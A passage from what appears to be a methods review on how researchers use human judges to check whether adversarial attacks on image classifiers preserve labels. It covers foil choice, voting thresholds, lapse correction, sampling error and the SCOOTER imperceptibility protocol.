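Foils are the wrong answers that researchers offer alongside the answer being tested. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that weak foils explained much of the agreement. One of the patterns contains a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". If the alternatives are "bagel", "penguin" and "keyboard", people can pick "volcano" from the colour alone. The team kept ten of the 48 patterns and gave 100 people random foils and another 100 people foils that shared some visible feature with the picture. For the volcano, the similar foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

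People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% of the time with the similar ones, when guessing would give 25%. The network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the similar ones, and was still more than 99% confident in its answer. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out the other labels, which works only if those labels are unlikely.

Zhou and Firestone had also tried a harder foil, using the network's second choice as the alternative answer, and average agreement with the network's first choice fell from 74% to 62%. Dujmović and colleagues object that a network with over 99% confidence in its first choice has no serious second choice, so this foil may not be the one people find most tempting.

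The choice of pictures mattered just as much. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five patterns for each label, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the labelled object. New groups then saw either the best or the worst pattern for each label, with the alternative labels chosen at random. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst, though the network's confidence was the same for both. In another experiment, the team generated their own static-like images and asked people which of three matched a label. People did no better than guessing overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

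These images might have exploited the quirks of one network, so the last experiment used 20 patterns that nearly all of ten different networks labelled the same way. People still agreed with the networks more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils were similar. So people don't necessarily choose the label that many networks agree on.

Firestone was a named reviewer of the first draft of the article by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the comments with the final version. Firestone replied that agreement remained above chance in most of the experiments, and that the original claim was modest. The creators of the fooling images had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and the 2019 study set out only to show that this was wrong. Firestone also called the choice of foils close to "double-dipping", because the researchers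 picked labels that seemed to them to fit a picture, and other people unsurprisingly agreed.

The published version answers part of this criticism. The researchers had chosen the best and worst patterns themselves in the draft, but in the published version they used the vote of 100 people instead. They still chose the similar foils by eye. Firestone's other point also holds, because 28.5% is significantly more than 25%. Both sides accept that people were making educated guesses from superficial features, so most of the dispute is about how to describe a small agreement. For designing a validity study, it matters more that agreement nearly halved when the researchers changed only the foils.

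The same thing can happen when the answer under test is the original label. Suppose an attack reduces a horse to a brown smear. If the options are "horse", "ship", "airplane" and "truck", most people will choose "horse" because of the colour, and the attack will look more valid than it is. If the options include "deer" and "dog", people's answers will be split among the animals, showing that they can no longer recognise the horse.

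For CIFAR-10, researchers can simply offer all ten classes. People then have the same possible answers as the network, and nobody has to decide which wrong answers to include. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too many for this. Firestone points out that even with 48 labels on the screen, people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read them all. A shorter list should contain the original label, the network's answer and the classes that people most often confuse with the original on clean images. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing these classes before they see any results, or have a separate group of people choose them.

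### Is the network's label acceptable?

Another way to avoid the long list is to show a single label and ask whether it fits. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked a standard ResNet-101 network with perturbed photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, cutting its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They showed each perturbed photograph to five crowd workers with the network's new answer and asked whether that class was relevant to the image. They accepted the network's label if at least four of the five said yes.

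The workers accepted 22.01% of the labels, and the paper's error rates indicate that this is a share of the answers the attack turned from right to wrong. Those made up 69.35% of all the answers (77.31 minus 7.96). Counting the accepted labels as correct lowers the error rate under attack from 92.04% to 76.78%, and this drop of 15.26 points is 22% of 69.35. Robust accuracy would then be 23% instead of 8%.

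Stock and Cisse also asked workers the same question about clean photographs that the network got wrong. Accepting the workers' judgement lowered the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%, which means that they approved about 58% of the network's supposed mistakes. Since workers often approved these labels without any attack, their answers don't show that the attack changed the true label of a fifth of the pictures. Stock and Cisse largely attribute these approvals to ImageNet's practice of giving each photograph one label when many show several things. For example, a picture labelled "airliner" also shows a wing, and "wing" is another class.

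Much of the 22% could also come from photographs that show several objects. One attacked picture, which the network relabelled "ambulance", shows a jeep that had a red cross on it before the attack. Stock and Cisse let the attack push the network towards any wrong answer, and the label of another object in the picture is often easy to reach. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in about a third of ImageNet's validation images, so the attack had many such opportunities.

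The perturbation was also small. The attack took at most ten steps of 0.001, so if Stock and Cisse used the usual scale from 0 to 1, no pixel value changed by more than about 2.6 levels out of 255. A change that small, made using a standard network, is very unlikely to make people see a different object. Gaziv and colleagues found that even far larger perturbations made using standard networks had little effect on people.

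We can't calculate the exact share due to multiple objects, because nobody asked the workers whether "ambulance" was also relevant to the clean jeep. If they would have accepted nearly as many of these labels for the clean versions, the attack barely changed what people see. Workers may also have accepted some labels because "relevant" is a lenient word, or because they couldn't tell similar dog breeds apart. The 22% is good evidence that the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors, but it is not an estimate of how many images became invalid.

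In a second round, Stock and Cisse showed the workers only the eight regions of each picture that had most influenced the network's answer. Acceptance of the labels rose from 22% to 31%, although the attack and the labels were the same. Stock and Cisse inspected pictures on which the two rounds differed and found that the label usually looked wrong for the whole picture. The regions either singled out a real object that was easy to overlook, such as a tripod, or removed the surroundings that made the label implausible. Showing only these regions may help someone understand a network's mistake, but a validity study should show the whole picture, because that is what the original label describes.

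### Five questions about one picture

Suppose an attack makes the muzzle of a horse in a photograph look slightly like a dog's, and the network now labels the image "dog". People with plenty of time to look still see a horse. The table shows how they might answer each kind of question.

| Question | Likely answer | What the answer measures | Does it test validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is this?" | A horse | The label people give the picture | Yes |
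| "Is 'horse' an acceptable label?" | Yes | Whether the original label still fits | Yes |
| "Is 'dog' an acceptable label?" | No | Whether the network's answer is really a mistake | Not by itself |
| "What would a machine say?" | A dog | Whether people can guess the network's mistake | No |
| "Which looks more like a dog, this or the clean picture?" | This one | Whether the perturbation influences perception | No |

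Two of these answers may come from people who would say "horse" if asked what the picture shows, so neither answer is enough to conclude that the attack turned a horse into a dog.

Asking "What is this?" is the most direct test, and the question itself doesn't suggest an answer. A list of choices can still suggest one, so only free naming avoids this completely. With free naming, though, someone has to decide whether "pony" counts as "horse" and whether to accept an answer as general as "animal". The question also works badly when an image contains several objects, as in the wedding photograph labelled "picket fence".

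Asking whether the original label is acceptable works for images that contain several objects and for any number of classes. But the label can change what people see. Zhou and Firestone note that labels help people identify objects, especially in ambiguous or degraded pictures, and that some fooling images "make sense" once you know the network's answer. For example, a person who sees only a brown smear might make out legs after reading "horse".

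Researchers can measure how readily people accept a suggested label by including labels that are certainly wrong. If people accept "horse" for 90% of the attacked horses and 3% of clear pictures of ships, their approval is evidence that the attacked images still look like horses. If they also accept it for half the brown smears that were never horses, that evidence is much weaker. It is also better to ask "What is this?" before mentioning the label, so that the suggestion can't affect the first answer.

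A study needs to ask people separately whether the network's label fits the image. Both "jeep" and "ambulance" may fit the jeep with the red cross. A study that asked only about "jeep" would count the attack as valid and the network as wrong, while one that asked only about "ambulance" would show that the network was right but not that "jeep" still fit. Asking about both labels, for both the clean and attacked versions, shows whether a photograph has two correct labels or has lost its original one.

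### "None of these", "cannot tell" and confidence

Forced choice makes people name a class even when they see no object. Suppose 100 people look at a badly damaged picture of a horse. Thirty can still make out the horse, and the other 70 see no object and guess evenly among the classes on offer.

| Answers on offer | People who answer "horse" | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse" and "dog" | 30 + 35 = 65 | Horse |
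| The ten CIFAR-10 classes | 30 + 7 = 37 | Horse |
| The ten classes and "cannot tell" | 30 | Cannot tell |

With two options, a clear majority appears to recognise the horse. With ten, "horse" is still by far the most common answer, because the guesses are spread over all the classes. A study that labelled images by the most common answer would call this one a horse in both cases, although 70 of the 100 people saw nothing in it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* includes a "Cannot tell" button because researchers otherwise can't separate recognition from lucky guesses once a perturbation has destroyed most of the information.

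"None of these" is for images that clearly show something outside the ten classes, such as a goat, whether the attack produced it or it was in the original photo. A study that offers only this answer or only "Cannot tell" will mix such images with ones that show no object clearly. Offering both takes little extra effort and helps separate the two groups.

People may also use these buttons to avoid effort. A cautious person may press "cannot tell" for pictures they would have got right with a little thought, which makes the attack look more destructive than it is. Researchers can check for this using the clean images. If someone presses the button for one clean picture in five while most people hardly ever do, their use of it on attacked pictures reflects their own habits more than the effect of the attack.

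A confidence rating shows how unsure people are about the label they chose, which the choice alone does not. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) had 200 people choose one of ten labels for each fooling image and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. People agreed with the network more often than chance for all three types of image, but their confidence was far below the network's 99.6%.

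Comparing the two confidence figures directly is risky, because a network's confidence is computed from its class scores, while people rate theirs on a scale that each person uses differently. It is safer to compare people's ratings for attacked pictures with their ratings for clean ones, as Sharif and colleagues did in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Fazlija and colleagues also preferred a graded scale to a forced choice when they asked how modified a picture looked.

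Confidence ratings are most useful when people give the wrong answer. If ten people confidently call a perturbed image of a horse a dog, the image is probably deceptive. If they are unsure, they may have picked the most likely animal for a brown shape, and the image is better described as ambiguous. A forced choice without ratings would produce ten votes for "dog" in both cases.

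## Turning answers into a verdict on each image

Suppose four people look at an attacked picture of a horse. Two answer "horse", one "dog" and one "deer". Researchers can only keep the picture in the benchmark or remove it, so they need a rule for turning the four answers into "valid" or "invalid".

### The rules in use

Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and the AI model GPT-4 rate attacked images. They count an image as valid if at least two of the four raters give the original label, or if one human gives it with high confidence. Stock and Cisse accepted a label when at least four of five crowd workers approved it, and Brown and colleagues required every judge to agree. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used a majority vote of five workers, who could press "N/A" if an image showed no class. On real MNIST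 digits, 99.6% of the majority answers matched the dataset's labels.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that small changes can give a digit a new label, so they counted a success only if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new digit. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to show that attacks destroy labels, so they let an image keep its label on fairly weak evidence. Both rules make the researchers' own claim harder to support. The majority rule of Song and colleagues is less cautious, because their attack succeeded when people gave the intended label, and three votes out of five were enough. The two-of-four rule is unsuitable for showing that an attack preserves labels, because it makes that claim easy to support.

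The strictness of a percentage threshold also depends on how many people judge each image. A 70% threshold requires seven of ten observers, but four of five (80%) or five of six (83%). Forty people gave Tramèr and colleagues 2,000 answers about altered digits, or roughly six per image, so their rule was probably stricter in practice than its stated percentage.

### How often each rule goes wrong

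If each of n people independently gives the original label with probability p, the chance that at least m of them give it is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

If nobody can see anything in a picture, four people guess among ten classes and p is 0.1. The probability that none of them picks the original label is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The probability that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%. The remaining 5.2% is the chance that two or more pick it and the picture passes as valid.

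The table gives this figure for several rules, and also covers three other kinds of image. In the first, people are equally likely to choose the original class or another one. In the other two, each person has a 70% and a 90% chance, respectively, of giving the original label.

| Original label needed from | Guessers pass | Torn raters pass | Raters right 70% of the time fail | Raters right 90% of the time fail |
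|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 34% | 94% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 69% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 50% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 19% | 47% | 8.1% |
| 7 of 10 | Under 0.001% | 17% | 35% | 1.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 3.1% | 83% | 41% |

Bartoldson and colleagues considered calling an image invalid only if nobody gave its original label, but rejected this because some correct answers are lucky guesses. As the first row shows, requiring a second vote for that label cuts the share of unrecognisable pictures that pass by luck from about a third to a twentieth.

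The two-of-four rule is much weaker on pictures that look equally like a horse and a dog, since 69% of them pass. The four-of-five rule is better at rejecting these, but it also rejects 8.1% of pictures that nine people in ten would name correctly. A study that applied it to 1,000 such pictures would report about 81 as invalid even if the attack had done nothing. Researchers therefore need to apply the same rule to the clean versions.

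Adding observers reduces both kinds of error unless the true level of agreement is close to the threshold. With 40 people and a 70% threshold, a picture that splits the population evenly passes less than 1% of the time. But a picture that exactly 70% of the population would call a horse still fails a little over 40% of the time, and even a thousand observers would not make the verdict reliable. For pictures like this, publishing the share of people who saw a horse is more honest than relying on the verdict.

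All these figures are calculated as if every rater were equally likely to be right about a given image. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the original label for only 44% of the images. If three people are each right 70% of the time and the fourth rater 44%, then 13% of images fail the two-of-four rule instead of 8.4%.

### What the confidence clause adds

The second half of the rule, "or one confident human", matters only when exactly one of the four raters gives the original label and that rater is a person. It can rescue such an image but can never remove one. For guessers, the chance of exactly one correct human and no other correct rater is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 21.9%. If c is the chance that the correct person reports high confidence, the full rule passes

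$$0.052 + 0.219\,c$$

of unrecognisable pictures. That is 5.2% if nobody is ever confident about a guess and 27% if everybody always is. For evenly torn raters the range is 69% to 88%, and for raters who are right 70% of the time the failure rate lies between 2.7% and 8.4%.

No calculation can narrow these ranges, because c depends on how people use the confidence buttons, and it can vary between people and types of picture. Bartoldson and colleagues found that confident answers were typically correct, which supports the clause. But they told people to choose "low" only if it was "very hard to deduce the label", so someone with moderate doubts would have counted as confident.

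The clause also ignores confidence in wrong answers. If one person confidently says "horse" and two others confidently say "dog", the image counts as valid. That verdict may be right if the first person noticed an ear that the others missed, and wrong if that person misread a smudge.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an invalid image deceptive if most of the humans give the same wrong answer as the network. With three people, two matching answers are enough, and people guessing at random would produce them about 2.8% of the time. That rate is low enough to make the category meaningful, although two people who choose "dog" for a brown blur may just share a habit of guessing "dog".

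### Averages and weighted votes

Some studies give no verdict on individual images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified images covered by a geometric pattern, with 25 images at each difficulty level. Average accuracy was above 93% at every level, which the paper treats as confirming that the images were valid. If all six people saw the same 25 images, a 7% error rate would be about ten errors. Each error could be on a different image that the other five people recognised, or six of the errors could be on one image that nobody recognised. The average supports the claim that most of the images were valid, but it can't be used to identify the ones that weren't.

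Another approach gives more weight to reliable people. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked five crowd workers whether each of several proposed labels fitted a photograph. They combined the votes using Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each worker's error rates from all the answers and weights the votes accordingly. They also compared a simple majority vote with labels from five computer-vision experts on 256 images. The experts agreed with 90.8% of the labels accepted by majority vote, but the vote found only 71.8% of the labels the experts accepted. A label may therefore be correct even if a majority of crowd workers doesn't confirm it. Even with the weighted method, 3,163 of the 50,000 photographs ended up with no label, although none of the photographs had been attacked.

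Weighting answers by each person's reliability works best when many people have labelled many of the same images. It is riskier in an attack study, because someone who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may see the attacked images differently. Estimating reliability from clean images reduces this risk.

### Catching careless answers

Online observers are sometimes distracted, and some press buttons at random to finish quickly. Reznik and colleagues looked for four signs of this:

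- answers given in under a second
- mistakes on five attention checks, which were ordinary photographs with an obvious answer
- different answers to the same picture when 30 trials came round again at the end
- runs of more than five identical answers

The exclusion limits came from a pilot study and were applied unchanged, which excluded 4 of 64 people. Setting limits beforehand matters because a researcher who adjusts them after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, drop people whose answers are inconvenient.

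Each check can miss careless people or exclude careful ones. Someone guessing between two options passes all five attention checks about 3% of the time, but someone who pays attention on nine trials out of ten will usually pass. Repeated trials are better at revealing occasional carelessness, but an honest observer may change their mind about a picture that could be a horse or a dog. Excluding people for inconsistent answers to attacked images would remove some of the doubt the study is trying to measure, so it is safer to judge consistency on clean images. A minimum response time also has to suit the task, since half a second may be enough to recognize a clear picture of a ship.

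Researchers should never exclude participants for disagreeing with the original labels of attacked images. Doing so would leave only participants who still see the original object, so nearly every attack would look valid.

### Correcting for lapses

People who pass the checks still lose attention now and then. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials on which someone answers without regard to the image. Suppose these answers fall evenly on the k options. If p is the chance of a particular answer when the person is paying attention, the observed share will be

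$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

and rearranging this gives the standard correction:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - \lambda/k}{1-\lambda}$$

If a person with a lapse rate of 0.1 names the original class on 60% of trials with nine options, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.011) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.65.

Gaziv and colleagues estimated λ from the ten trials per session that showed plain shapes. They assumed an attentive person would always get these right, so an accuracy of a gives λ = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − 1/k). Their supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports a median lapse rate of 0% and a mean of 4.9%, so the correction made little difference to their results. They had already screened out anyone who got fewer than nine of ten catch trials right in a practice task.

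Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each person's lapse rate. One mistake gives an estimate of 11%, and someone whose true rate is 5% has a 63% chance of making no mistakes. The correction can also produce impossible shares above 1. A person with an estimated lapse rate of 10% who names the original class every time gets a corrected share of 1.10.

The correction applies to averages and can't fix the verdict on a single image, because nobody knows which of its four answers were lapses. Lapses usually make an attack look more destructive than it is. For example, with ten classes and a lapse rate of 0.1, raters who would otherwise be right 70% of the time are right only 64%, so the two-of-four rule fails 13.6% of images instead of 8.4%.

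### Sampling images and sampling people

A study that labels only some of an attack's images has to allow for sampling error, since a different sample could have contained a higher or lower share of invalid images. If 10% of 400 randomly chosen images are invalid, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 13%. With 4,000 images, it narrows to about 9% to 11%. Labelling every image removes this error, as long as the claim covers only those images.

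The observers are a sample, just as the images are. Suppose three observers label the same large set of attacked images and fail to recognise 20%, 28% and 36% of them. The average is 28%, but with only three people, the 95% interval for the average in the wider population runs from about 8% to 48%. Testing more images would give a more precise figure for each of the three people, but it wouldn't show how other people differ from them. Thirty observers with the same spread would narrow the interval to between 25% and 31%.

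When everyone labels every image, the standard error of the average combines both sources:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_I}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_P\,n_I}}$$

Here n_P and n_I are the numbers of people and images, σ_P and σ_I measure how much answers vary between people and between images, and σ_E measures the remaining variation. The next table uses assumed values of 8, 30 and 35 percentage points for σ_P, σ_I and σ_E, which are plausible if about two-thirds of all answers match the original label.

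| People | Images | Answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2,629 | 7,887 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 263 | 7,890 | 2.4 |

The second row matches the size of the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which three team members each labelled 2,629 attacked images. Even if the three had labelled more images, the standard error would not have fallen below 4.6 points. The last row has almost the same number of answers but half the error. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have put some of the images into a public online quiz. Their data are good evidence of what the three team members saw, but much weaker evidence of what people in general would see. Zhou and Firestone tested many people on few pictures, so they could generalise more safely to other people than to other pictures.

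A common mistake is to treat 7,887 answers as 7,887 independent observations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this mistake using safety ratings of chatbot conversations and toxicity ratings of online comments. They simulated comparisons between two AI models, one slightly worse than the other. With 5,000 ratings of the conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis accounted for who gave each rating, and 0.019 when it didn't. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none.) With the comments, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings when the analysis accounted for the batches in which people had worked, but only 500 seemed to be enough when it ignored them. The same problem arises in image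 studies whenever one person labels many images.

A mixed-effects model avoids it by giving each person and each image its own adjustment. For person i and image j, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

where p_ij is the chance that the person gives the original label, and A_ij is 1 if they saw the attacked version and 0 if they saw the clean one. The term u_i is higher for people who are good at the task, and v_j is higher for images that are easy. The model estimates how widely both vary, and the uncertainty in β₁, the effect of the attack, then reflects both samples. A fuller version also lets the attack affect some people and some images more than others, which is realistic here. But three people are too few to estimate how much people vary, and no model can make up for that.

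Resampling is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. Reznik and colleagues drew new sets of people and images at random from their data 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. Gaziv and colleagues also resampled both people and images. Resampling only the images would have left out the differences between people.

The best number of people to ask about each image depends on the goal. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible comparisons between AI models than collecting fewer ratings on more items. A team estimating the share of invalid images can likewise use fewer images and ask more people about each. Cleaning a benchmark requires checking every image, but the team can start with five answers per image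 and then ask more people about those near the threshold.

### How far people agree with each other

If people disagree about a set of images, no network can match all their answers, so the level of agreement between people limits the score that a network, or another person, can reasonably reach.

The ceiling on a network's agreement with people depends on how researchers calculate it. Suppose 90% of people call a picture a horse and 10% call it a dog. Someone who always gives the majority answer will match 90% of individual answers, but two randomly chosen people will agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either may be in the minority. Reznik and colleagues found a similar gap. Pairs of people agreed on 81.3% of the generated images, while the majority of the other nine observers predicted a person's answer 85.9% of the time. Including the person's own vote in the majority raised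 this to 88.1%, which is slightly too high because the vote is partly compared with itself. The true ceiling for a network is probably between 85.9% and 88.1%.

A network that matches 80% of individual answers on images like these therefore does about as well as another person, but the same score on clear photographs of ships would be poor. When Reznik and colleagues looked only at answers people had marked as certain, the lower figure rose to around 93%.

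Nearly everyone may call an attacked horse a dog, so high agreement doesn't show that an attack preserved the label. The ceiling measures only how consistent people are, so a study must also compare their answers with the original label.

### What a study has to report

Readers who disagree with a study's rule should be able to apply another one. They can't do this if the study reports only the number of valid images. If it reports a count of the answers for each image, they can replace a 70% threshold with a simple majority, but they need a file with one row for every answer to drop a confidence requirement or correct for lapses.

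| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every answer, with an image number and an anonymous code for the observer | Apply any threshold, weight the observers, and calculate sampling error over both people and images |
| The options on offer, including "cannot tell" | Calculate how often guessers would pass |
| Confidence ratings and the exact instructions for giving them | Apply, change or drop a confidence clause |
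| Answers for the clean versions, and which version each person saw first | Find images that people misread before the attack |
| Response times, attention checks, repeated trials and the answers of excluded people | Redo the exclusions and the lapse correction |
| The images, their original labels and the network's answers | Separate deceptive images from ambiguous ones and rescore the network |

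The study also has to state its exact rule, including how it treats ties, and whether the researchers chose the rule before seeing the answers. "Majority" can mean more than half of the votes or just the most common answer. If two of five people say "horse" and the others say "dog", "deer" and "cannot tell", the picture counts as a horse only under the second meaning. In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues used the 70% threshold to measure how often their attack succeeded and the most common answer to choose the images for testing networks.

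Individual answers also help readers find mistakes. For one attack on 100 digits, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images on which people agreed on a new label, 34 on which they agreed on the original one and 18 with no agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one number must be wrong, and only a recount of the answers can show which.

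## Testing attacks that have no size limit

A perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change an image, though it doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its label. Researchers call attacks without such a limit unrestricted. An attacker could repaint the grey wall behind a horse bright blue, which changes thousands of pixel values by far more than 8/255 but leaves the horse as it was. Another attacker could redraw the whole photograph, and we couldn't tell from the size of the change whether the result still shows a horse. Researchers therefore have to ask people to check the labels of images from unrestricted attacks.

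### How the attacks work

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes one attack that recolours a photograph and another that changes its texture. The recolouring attack, cAdv, removes the original colours and gives the grey picture to a network trained to colour photographs. The network also takes small patches of colour as hints, and the attack adjusts these hints and their positions until the classifier gives the wrong answer. To keep the picture plausible, the attack starts with true colours from regions where the network's colour predictions are confident, such as a grey road. It lets colours vary more elsewhere, since an umbrella, for example, could be almost any colour. The texture attack, tAdv, copies texture from a photograph of the wrong class, preferably one that already resembles the original.

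Many newer attacks use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, steer this process towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Let x be the clean photograph, y its label, zₜ the unfinished picture and z₀ the finished one. If the attacker wants the network f to answer ỹ, the generator follows this direction at each step:

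$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p_y(z_t) + s_x\nabla_{z_t}\log p(x\mid z_t) + s_y\nabla_{z_t}\log p(f(z_0)=\tilde y\mid z_t)$$

The p_y term favours plausible pictures of class y. The s_x term keeps the result close to the photograph, and leaving it out produces a new picture instead of an altered photograph. The s_y term pushes the network towards the wrong answer. In one example, the attack removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier then identified a different kind of shark. At least one pixel value changed by 188 levels out of 255.

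Unlike the formula for PGD, this one includes a term meant to preserve the class. But that term depends on what the generator has learned about horses, which may differ from what people recognise as a horse. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates attack images from a written instruction and describes a related problem. If the attack searches through the whole generating process, it is hard to tell whether it has fooled the classifier or the generator. The generator may have produced something that isn't a horse, in which case the classifier is right not to label it "horse".

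An early experiment by Song and colleagues shows how often this can happen. They generated 1,000 pictures of each handwritten digit, all of which the network under attack got wrong. For one network, people gave the intended digit for 88.8% of the pictures overall but for only 57.3% of the intended 1s. For another, the figures were 86.6% and 48.3%. An automatic check that took the intended digit as the correct label would have counted every picture as a successful attack, even though people did not see about half of the intended 1s as 1s.

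### The SCOOTER protocol

Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER to test whether people notice unrestricted changes. They outlined a prototype in *How Real Is Real?* (2024) and posted the full protocol in July 2025. It runs online and has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who say that they speak fluent English and aren't colour-blind.
2. Each person looks at five colour-vision test pictures and names the digit in each, or reports that there isn't one. A single mistake rules them out.
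3. After reading about common kinds of editing, they see six pairs of pictures and have to pick the edited one in at least five.
4. They rate 106 images, one at a time, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). Fifty are unaltered photographs, 50 are attacked images and six are attention checks.
5. Researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more of the attention checks. Three of these are badly distorted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular rating.

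The whole task takes about 18 minutes. A study with 50 usable participants costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the checks.

The checks exclude many people. In the first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people and kept 74. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, 16 failed the comprehension test, five failed the attention checks, and another 16 dropped out or had technical problems. Everyone had said beforehand that their colour vision was normal. Many failed the colour-vision test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", so the test probably catches careless people as well as colour-blind ones.

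The software chooses each person's images at random, so people judge whether an attacked image looks edited without a side-by-side comparison with its original.

Fazlija and colleagues settled on 50 participants after drawing 50 million random groups of that size from the people in each of their first three experiments. The average ratings barely varied between groups. This overstates how stable the averages are, because any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share at least 39 members, so they differ less than two independent groups would. The effects they later found were large enough that this doesn't change the main result, but it could matter for an attack that people hardly notice.

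### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

To establish that an attack is imperceptible, researchers have to show that people rate attacked and real images about equally, which an ordinary significance test can't do. Suppose a small study finds that real images score 0.3 points higher, with a standard error of 0.4. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1, so the attack could still be very obvious. If a non-significant result counted as success, researchers could make almost any attack look imperceptible by recruiting very few people.

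Fazlija and colleagues instead use two one-sided tests. They first choose a margin within which they will treat the ratings as equivalent, in this case 0.2 points. Let D be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of attacked images, and SE its standard error. The tests use

$$t_L=\frac{D+0.2}{SE}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_U=\frac{D-0.2}{SE}$$

A large positive t_L is evidence that D is above −0.2, and a large negative t_U is evidence that it is below 0.2. The ratings count as equivalent only if both results are significant.

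AdvPP, the least noticeable of the six attacks in the main study, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images, so D is 0.59 − (−0.52) = 1.11. In the lower test, adding 0.2 gives 1.31, which is highly significant, so people clearly did not find the attacked images more real than the photographs. In the upper test, subtracting 0.2 gives 0.91, but the result must be well below zero to pass, so AdvPP fails with a p-value of 1.000. With a standard error of 0.05, an attack would need a D of less than about 0.12 to pass.

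The p-value here is so close to 1 that the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have a p-value close to 0, which is strong evidence that people noticed the attack. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove this, since a study with too few participants would also fail.

The margin is harder to justify. Fazlija and colleagues based it on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between their simulated groups, so it reflects noise in the study rather than how large a difference would matter to an attacker. Averages can also hide a few images that are obviously fake. If 5% of an attack's images scored −2 and the rest scored 0.9, the same as real photographs, the attack's average would be only 0.145 lower than that of real photographs. In a large enough study, the attack would then count as imperceptible.

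### What people noticed

The main study tested six attacks with a total of 346 people. The images came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing one ImageNet object and no visible editing. The attacks targeted a robust ResNet-50 that had classified all the clean photographs correctly.

| Attack | What it does | Attempts that fooled the network | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap |
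|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Generates an image that balances a wrong answer against similarity to the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Searches for a new image using a diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Shifts the hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the photograph inside a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
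| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colouring network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the six attacks was imperceptible, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, designed to fool networks without access to them, also failed in a separate study of 50 people. Its gap was 1.01, and only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled the network.

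People who saw images from AdvPP and ACA also rated the real photographs lower and took longer over the task. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtler changes made people suspicious of every image. An attacked image's score depends partly on what else people saw, which is a good reason to compare it with the scores the same people gave to real images.

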